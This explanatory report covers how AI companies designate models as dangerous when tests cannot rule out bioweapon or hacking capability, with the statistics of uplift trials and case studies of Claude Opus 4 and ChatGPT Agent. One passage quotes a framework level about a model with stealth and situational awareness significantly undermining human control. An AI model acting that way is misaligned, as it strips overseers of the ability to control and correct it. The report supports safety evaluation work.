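# Designating AI models as dangerous because the risk cannot be ruled out

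## What it means to say that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Before AI companies release their most advanced models, they test them for capabilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Since May 2025, companies have several times announced that they could not tell from these tests whether a new model had such a capability, and that they would apply their stricter rules to it anyway. Such a decision is a precautionary designation, meaning that the company treats the model as having a dangerous capability because the evidence cannot exclude it. If the model lacks the capability, the designation is a false alarm.

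The practice began in May 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stronger protections without having determined that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI did the same for biological and chemical risks with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer by itself. Claude Mythos 5 followed in 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers it under a newly revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in the model it released four weeks later as GPT-6 Astra.

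### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

These companies each applied their own safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the protections it must have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

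Governments have since given these documents some legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points to two laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice that obliges it to submit a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. What would count as a violation remains legally unclear, so it matters what a framework prescribes when test results are inconclusive.

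The core of a framework is an if-then rule. The "if" is a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: "The ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The "then" is a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Some guard against misuse, for instance by filtering out dangerous answers. The rest protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters. ASL-3 is meant to withstand criminal groups, terrorist organisations and other non-state attackers, but not a state that targets the company specifically.

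OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model makes known ways of causing such harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and safeguards must already be in place during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw still unknown to the software's makers.

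Most of the weapons thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other means they have. The companies define those other means differently. OpenAI compares its biology threshold with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2), and its baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore meet one of these thresholds but not another. The companies also don't define "significantly" or "meaningful" numerically. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, every company scored below 25% on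 defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### When the tests leave the question open

After testing, a company may be able to show with adequate confidence that the model has the capability, which rules it in, or that the model lacks it, which rules it out, or it may be unable to show either. Companies cannot have a volunteer build a working pathogen, so they rely on proxy tests, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. These tests can overstate or understate what the model can do. A low score may also reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out the model's best performance.

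An if-then rule doesn't settle what a company should do when nobody knows whether the "if" holds, but the company still has to decide how to handle the model. If it releases the model on ordinary terms while the question is open, it has in practice treated the model as safe. A framework therefore needs a default for the undecided case.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had an explicit one, and it put the burden on showing safety. To keep a model under the ordinary protections, ASL-2, Anthropic had to establish that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The policy set out four parts to that showing:

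- a convincing map of the ways in which someone could misuse the model, with no serious route left untested;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- elicitation at the level of a realistic attacker, on a version of the model without its safety training;
- a forecast of how far results might improve before the next full round of testing.

If the company could not make the required showing, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company anticipated in a footnote that this could last for "a substantial period", when it could not clear models even though they were not demonstrably close to the threshold. A company that moved a model up to ASL-3, even only because of doubt, also had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

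This default is demanding on paper, but its strictness in practice depends on who judges whether a capability has been ruled out. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, made the final decision. Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The new version instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

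OpenAI's framework has no written default for cases of doubt. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI does not specify which protections apply during that research. Two of its provisions are more cautious. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal decision. But "likely" is a much higher bar than "cannot rule out", and a model with a one-in-ten chance of having the capability would not meet it. OpenAI went further than its framework required with Astra, tightening controls and pausing some internal work on the model before the assessment was finished.

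OpenAI has since signalled that it will change the text. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the framework out of step with the systems it was building. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. If OpenAI makes this a rule, the burden of proof will move towards the developer, roughly where Anthropic put it in 2025.

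Google DeepMind handles doubt mainly through early alerts. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, and since April 2026 it has also had Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less extreme risks. For each critical level, it sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach while still some distance short of that level, which leaves a safety buffer until the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. The response will usually involve safeguards, but it can also involve resetting the alert if the company judges that the model is still distant from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

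Google DeepMind's final decision places the burden of proof differently from Anthropic's in 2025. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable, and if the model has reached one, safeguards must follow. The framework has no separate rule for an assessment that indicates neither. An early alert therefore serves partly as a default, but only as long as the company doesn't move the alert. One of the tracked levels is an exception, because a model reaches it when the danger cannot be ruled out. Its definition requires stealth and situational awareness such that, absent further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

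### Four claims that news reports run together

In these frameworks, calling a model dangerous means that it has the capability a threshold describes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, states, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". This is a factual claim about what the model can do with the right tools and access, and good test results can support it or count against it.

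A statement that a model may be dangerous describes the state of the evidence. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the same threshold.

A company can decide to treat a model as dangerous whether or not it believes the model is dangerous. For example, one of Anthropic's reasons for applying safeguards to Opus 4 was that adopting them early let the company develop and refine them before they were needed. That reason would hold even for a model that was probably harmless.

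The claim that the remaining risk is low concerns the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic defines the remaining risk as what is left "after accounting for our mitigations", and has assessed it in periodic Risk Reports since February 2026. These are separate from system cards, the reports that companies publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The remaining risk can be low even when everyone agrees that the model is highly capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra two days after the company had classified it as Critical, and the case for release relied on strengthened protections. If those protections fail, a low estimate of the remaining risk is no longer valid, but the finding about capability still is.

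Press reports mistake these claims for one another in both directions. According to a summary line in Constantin's article, Astra "neared" the critical threshold, which puts it below the line. According to the opening sentence, the model "may have reached" the threshold, which leaves the matter open. The article also presents the framework as the document for deciding whether a model is "too dangerous to ship". This is wrong, because crossing a threshold determines which safeguards have to come first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) errs the other way. It explains the Critical designation as meaning that Astra "can potentially" find and exploit unknown flaws, when OpenAI had by then said that it can. The "potentially" may be shorthand for "with the right tools and access", but a reader would take it for doubt.

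### How much confidence ruling out takes

The phrase "cannot rule out" contains no estimate of risk, and OpenAI's announcement of 7 August gave no probability that Astra had the capability.

The meaning of "we cannot rule it out" depends on a standard that usually goes unstated. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that a model has the capability, and suppose that a company counts the capability as ruled out only when *p* is at or below some limit *a*. Then "we cannot rule it out" means only that *p* is greater than *a*. To take hypothetical figures, if *a* is 1%, the company would say this about a model with a 2% chance of having the capability and about one with an 80% chance. If *p* is 5%, a second company that sets *a* at 10% would say it has ruled the capability out, while the first company, with the same model and the same results, would say it cannot. The frameworks put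 the standard in words such as "unlikely", "strong evidence" and "compelling case", so outsiders have to guess *a*.

Whether a capability can be ruled out depends on whether the claim covers later improvements to the model, as well as on the confidence required. Anthropic's 2025 showing allowed for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make in the months after testing, through better prompting or further training, including on stolen weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is over the threshold today and a further 6% chance that such improvements would carry it over. With a limit of 5%, a company could clear the model if it considered only today's risk, but not if it included the improvements, which bring the total to 7%.

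Uncertainty does not by itself produce a precautionary designation. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automating AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told investors in a filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. Still, an unsettled question had been enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards to Opus 4, whereas it treated Mythos 5.2 as below the threshold despite being uncertain.

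## Why tests often fail to settle whether a model is dangerous

In 2024 Luca Righetti, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that tests for dangerous biological capabilities are mostly useful for ruling out danger, not confirming it. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is probably safe, because if it can't answer the questions, it can't coach a beginner through making a weapon. But passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than coaching someone in a laboratory. Companies responded by making their tests harder, and later models passed many of those too.

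Righetti therefore asked whether a test that a company uses to rule out a capability is clearly easier than the dangerous task, and whether the model clearly fails it. To see why both matter, suppose testers start with a 20% probability that a model has the capability. A model that has it would pass the test 98% of the time, and a model that lacks it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 1%. If it passes, the probability rises only to 29%, so the company can neither clear the model nor call it dangerous. Now suppose the test isn't clearly easier than the dangerous task, and a model with the capability would fail it 30% of the time. A failure would then lower the probability only to 16%, so the company still couldn't clear the model.

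Righetti applied this to o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, since that takes hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI's laboratory study was unfinished, so the company cited three multiple-choice tests instead. In one of them, ProtocolQA, test-takers choose how to fix errors deliberately inserted into laboratory procedures. That is plausibly easier than guiding a beginner at the bench, so a clear failure would have supported OpenAI's conclusion. But o1-preview did not clearly fail. The final model scored 81%, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79%. OpenAI's system card left out the human score.

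On another of the three tests, which covers planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, o1-preview scored 39% and experts scored 60%. But a model could fail this test and still help someone copy a known pathogen. The test was written to see whether models could assist professional biologists, and that person might never face such questions.

### Models now pass most of the proxy tests

By mid-2025, few of the standard tests could still produce a clear failure. A few weeks after Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Question-and-answer benchmarks, which are sets of closed questions that a computer can mark, made up around 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Models were by then scoring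 close to the maximum on most of the publicly described benchmarks.

Of the three most common benchmarks, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left room for higher scores. Its questions cover problems in virology experiments, including the practical know-how that papers tend to leave out. Expert virologists with internet access average 22% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than the others and give its results some weight, but they remain sceptical of inferring real-world uplift from multiple-choice questions.

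The companies' other tests are hard to interpret because so little about them is public. For Opus 4, Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. It treated a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk. That group scored 25%, so the threshold, read literally, was 125%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Secrecy about weapons may justify withholding the marking scheme, but it is hard to see why it would justify withholding the scale. Anthropic still disclosed the most of the eight companies. It described ten biology tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any such tests.

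Writing for Epoch, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They thought the tests made it plausible, without giving strong evidence, that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that nobody could rule this out. That was enough under Anthropic's 2025 policy. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a company could have left the model under ordinary protections after seeing the same results.

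The tests have since become less useful for ruling out danger. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work by themselves, on three computer-based biology tasks. Every agent beat the median expert on every task. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti wrote that companies could once help rule out risks by showing that their models scored below experts, but that they can no longer do this on most biology benchmarks.

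### What testers fail to draw out, and who marks the answers

Even when a model clearly fails a test, the result settles little if the elicitation was weak. On the DNA-planning test, human experts use specialised software that o1-preview did not have. The omission may not have mattered, because the US AI Safety Institute saw no clear effect on the score when it gave the model such software. But months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a Google security team connected it to debugging tools and raised its scores on a set of hacking tasks from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%. A company can't tell in advance whether better tools would raise its model's score, and tests run at release can't include techniques invented later.

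Testing a model through the people who use it can also understate what the model can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems to solve at a computer, some with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and some with only the internet. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, though the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes a question. Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with beginners therefore measures what beginners currently get out of a model, which may be well below what a more practised user would get.

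When a computer can't mark a model's answers, companies turn to experts, often only a handful. If seven out of ten experts judge that a model gives dangerous help, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who would agree runs from about 35% to 93%. Experts also disagree about individual answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which at least four specialists scored each attack plan, and the researchers added another whenever two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. The pass mark is also a judgement. In an early biology trial, OpenAI treated an expert score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, and acknowledged that the number was fairly arbitrary.

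### How much protection does laboratory inexperience give?

Almost all of these tests are done on paper or on a screen. Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons argue that making a pathogen also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If lacking this skill is a major obstacle, a model could pass every written test and still be of little use to a terrorist.

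In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the policy research organisation RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that the barrier to building a biological weapon is overrated. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They also held conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

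That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The Norwegian case involved chemistry, and a case chosen because the man succeeded can't show how often people like him fail. Nobody tried the instructions from the conversations in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey do establish that models can put more of the procedure into words than sceptics had assumed, so a company can't rule out danger from a model just by arguing that the work requires tacit knowledge.

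Two small laboratory trials also tested for uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people and basic procedures. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. That counts slightly against the sceptics, although the procedures were easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of similar size with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It was mainly useful for working out how to run a larger trial.

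### The largest laboratory trial so far

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the larger trial in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory in 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used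 AI.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

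The other measures lean towards some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most visibly in growing cells (69% against 55%), where it also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant, though the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. They also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step.

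Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) Although the trial found no significant difference, the probability that AI helps at least somewhat is about 85% under this model.

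Real attackers might do worse than these participants, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But they might also do better. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks. Poor use of AI can't explain the whole result, though, since people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

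The trial also bears on the argument about tacit knowledge. Growing cells relies heavily on technique and judgement by eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right pieces and ingredients, which the models often got wrong, and fewer than one in five novices succeeded in either group. In November 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published an analysis of the participants' questions and the models' answers, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). It concluded that the models often gave wrong advice and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A week earlier, SecureBio had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory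 skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

If wrong advice from models held novices back in 2025, this trial's results will stop being reassuring as models improve. The results will stay reassuring for longer if the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. The transcripts suggest that wrong advice was the obstacle in assembling DNA, but novices with better advice might still fail to complete the experiment, and only a new trial could show whether they would now succeed.

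Experts had expected a much bigger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Companies rely on the judgement of experts like these when a test result is ambiguous.

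The trial also did not settle for forecasters how likely a catastrophic human-caused outbreak was. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A difference is statistically non-significant when chance alone could easily have produced it. A small trial will usually miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is not the same as evidence of no difference.

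If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10% in a trial with 76 people in each group, on average about four people would finish without AI and seven or eight with it. But if four finished without AI, twelve would have to finish with it for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. A trial of this size would detect the doubling only about one time in five. The other four times, the researchers would correctly report "no significant difference" even though AI had doubled the success rate. To detect the doubling four times in five, they would need about 380 people in each group.

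Hong and colleagues' trial had less statistical power than they had planned. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, a gap that 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. At the rates they observed, they estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

To rule uplift out, a company needs a different kind of test. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that AI has no effect and asks whether the data refute that. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that AI has an effect large enough to matter, and the data have to refute this instead. It works as follows:

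- Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the smallest increase in success that would worry them.
- They run the trial and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups.
- They may claim to have ruled out a worrying increase only if the whole interval lies below the margin. (A full equivalence test also checks for a large decrease, which doesn't matter for safety.)

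In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The trial would have ruled out a worrying increase if the smallest increase considered worrying were ten points, but not if it were five. When only about 6% of novices succeed unaided, a five-point increase nearly doubles the number who succeed.

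Smaller margins require much larger trials. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 235 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point increase, and nearly 1,500 in each group for a 2-point increase. A company also has to choose the margin, and it has no basis for that choice without numbers in the frameworks.

Even when everyone in a test fails, the true success rate may still be well above zero, especially if the test is small. If *n* people attempt a task and the true success rate is *r*, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. With 76 people the limit is about 4%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300 people, all of whom must fail. The approximation is too rough for a pilot with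 eight people, where the exact limit is 31%.

The same arithmetic applies when a model attempts a task by itself. If it fails a hacking task twenty times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, an attacker who can run it a hundred times would almost certainly succeed.

### Newer trials

AI companies still run uplift trials, and have not always kept to these distinctions. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection described a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the study "is not statistically significant" and that one participant's result was an extreme outlier, yet concludes that neither its own model Beam nor the rival model Kimi K3 "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small sample with an outlier leaves open whether either model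 helps novices. The trial was also meant to find out whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, and even a reliable finding of no difference could mean that both helped equally.

The Amazon study was far larger and more careful. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with either an unreleased model or only a search engine. They decided beforehand that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise a plan they had already written. Only the improvement in radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then added protections in that area, retested the model, and found it was below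 Amazon's limits.

For biology, the study found no material uplift. But each of these requirements, while guarding against false alarms, also makes a real effect easier to miss. The rule tests whether anyone has shown that the model helps, so an improvement that fails any one requirement is not counted. To rule uplift out, a company would have to check whether the upper end of each confidence interval lies below 10% of the scale. Gupta and colleagues did not set that test, though their data might well pass it in biology, where they saw the least uplift of the four areas.

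Trial results also go out of date. In 2023 RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using that summer's AI models, and found no significant difference between the plans made with and without AI. Two years later Anthropic reported similar planning trials, in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those using only the internet and made far fewer critical errors. The table compares more recent trials by the models they used.

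| Trial | Participants | Setting | Models | Published | Finding in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | Leading models of mid-2025, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | February 2026 | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | February 2026 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527, of whom 139 in biology | Written plans | One unnamed model before its release | July 2026 | No material uplift |
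| Reflection | A small group | Written plans | Beam before its release, Kimi K3 | November 2026 | Not significant |

The only laboratory trial in the table tested models that were out of date when the results appeared. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and by the month of publication Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. The two trials that tested models before release relied on written plans that nobody tried to carry out. So far, no published trial of any size has given a company laboratory evidence about a model it was still deciding whether to release.

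Time is a bigger obstacle than money, according to Righetti's post for METR. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies apply to each model in between. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

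## How companies have decided when the evidence was inconclusive

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to judge models' biological capabilities without laboratory evidence on the model in question. Twice in 2025, a company designated a model as dangerous solely because it could not rule out the risk. But in June 2026, Anthropic described a model as close to a threshold and judged it to be below. Hacking ability was easier to determine, and OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding in less than four weeks.

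### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic seems to have chosen stricter safeguards for its next leading model before it had the test results. It had kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model, under ordinary protections because it judged the model sufficiently far below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the model had improved somewhat on proxy tests for biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that release to put its next leading model under the stricter ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established the need, partly to gain practice with them.

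The test results were another reason for caution. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Outside experts also found its behaviour more worrying, and some reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

All of this evidence compares Opus 4 with earlier models. It shows only that Anthropic could no longer rely on its clearance of 3.7 Sonnet, not that Opus 4 was dangerous, because a model can be much more capable than its predecessor and still fall short of the threshold.

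The company was also slightly inconsistent about what the threshold required. In its policy, the threshold covers helping people make or obtain weapons *and* use them. The main text of the activation report keeps the "and", but a footnote has "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying". A model that helps someone plan how to obtain a virus, but not how to spread it, would meet only the footnote's version.

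The 2025 rule did not cover every new model, because Anthropic could still rule out a capability when a model was far enough below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested against the same threshold, showed modest improvements that "did not approach" the level of concern, and it stayed under ordinary protections. The company also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had final authority, though the activation report identifies the decision-makers only as "we".

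Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might return the model to the ordinary ASL-2 protections if not. It does not appear to have published an answer, and its later documents suggest that it dropped the question. In February 2026 Anthropic named Sonnet 4 as the most capable model it still ran under ASL-2 alone, which implies that it had not moved Opus 4 back. Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 still referred to "previous models for which we did not rule out CB-1", the threshold for known weapons.

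Once a company has installed the safeguards, it has little reason to finish assessing whether the model requires them. Anthropic now says that where its protections already keep a risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer is "less load-bearing" for the overall assessment. This is a reasonable use of testers' time, but it means that nobody outside the company can say whether the first precautionary designation was a false alarm.

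### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

OpenAI's High threshold for biology required that a model meaningfully help novices. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" of such help but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Its Safety Advisory Group had recommended treating the release as High.

OpenAI considered its earlier models "already on the cusp" of High. Each recent gain looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that several together could push a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the last one, finding a small difference every time, and never noticing that a model has crossed the threshold.

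The scores fit that account, because they put the Agent close to o3, a model that OpenAI had released in April without designating it:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, the Agent scored no higher than earlier models, though all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On open-ended questions about fixing laboratory procedures, it scored highest of the models but below the median expert's 42%.
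- On questions about tacit knowledge, every model beat the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, and none beat the 80% that the experts reached by consensus.

Eight people from SecureBio also tried the Agent. They judged it roughly as capable as o3, but better at tasks that reward finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two compare on the average question. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in the same way, the Agent failed just as o3 had. It did worse than o3 on two further tests, but those scores probably understate its ability, because the product had apparently changed during the testing and begun to answer after a few seconds' reasoning.

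If the Agent's results resembled o3's, it is hard to see why OpenAI designated only one of them High. OpenAI could point to the Agent's ability to search the web, which SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. But in OpenAI's test of long written questions about making a biological threat, the Agent and a version of o3 with web access both scored above 20% in every category.

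The framework also compares models with the tools available in 2021, so o3 is the wrong baseline for judging the Agent. If the Agent crossed the framework's threshold, o3 probably did too, since their scores were nearly the same. The July decision therefore seems to reflect a change in how OpenAI treated a level of ability it had already released, more than a discovery about a new model.

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns novices, so the experts' assessment supports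 a High designation less strongly than the rating alone would.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, mainly contractors trained in science or engineering but not biology. Each person took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one with only search engines and similar resources and one with the Agent available. The quizzes were about anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin.

| Quiz | Without the Agent | With the Agent | Difference (95% interval, calculated from the published averages) |
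|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (about −3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (about −13 to +11) |

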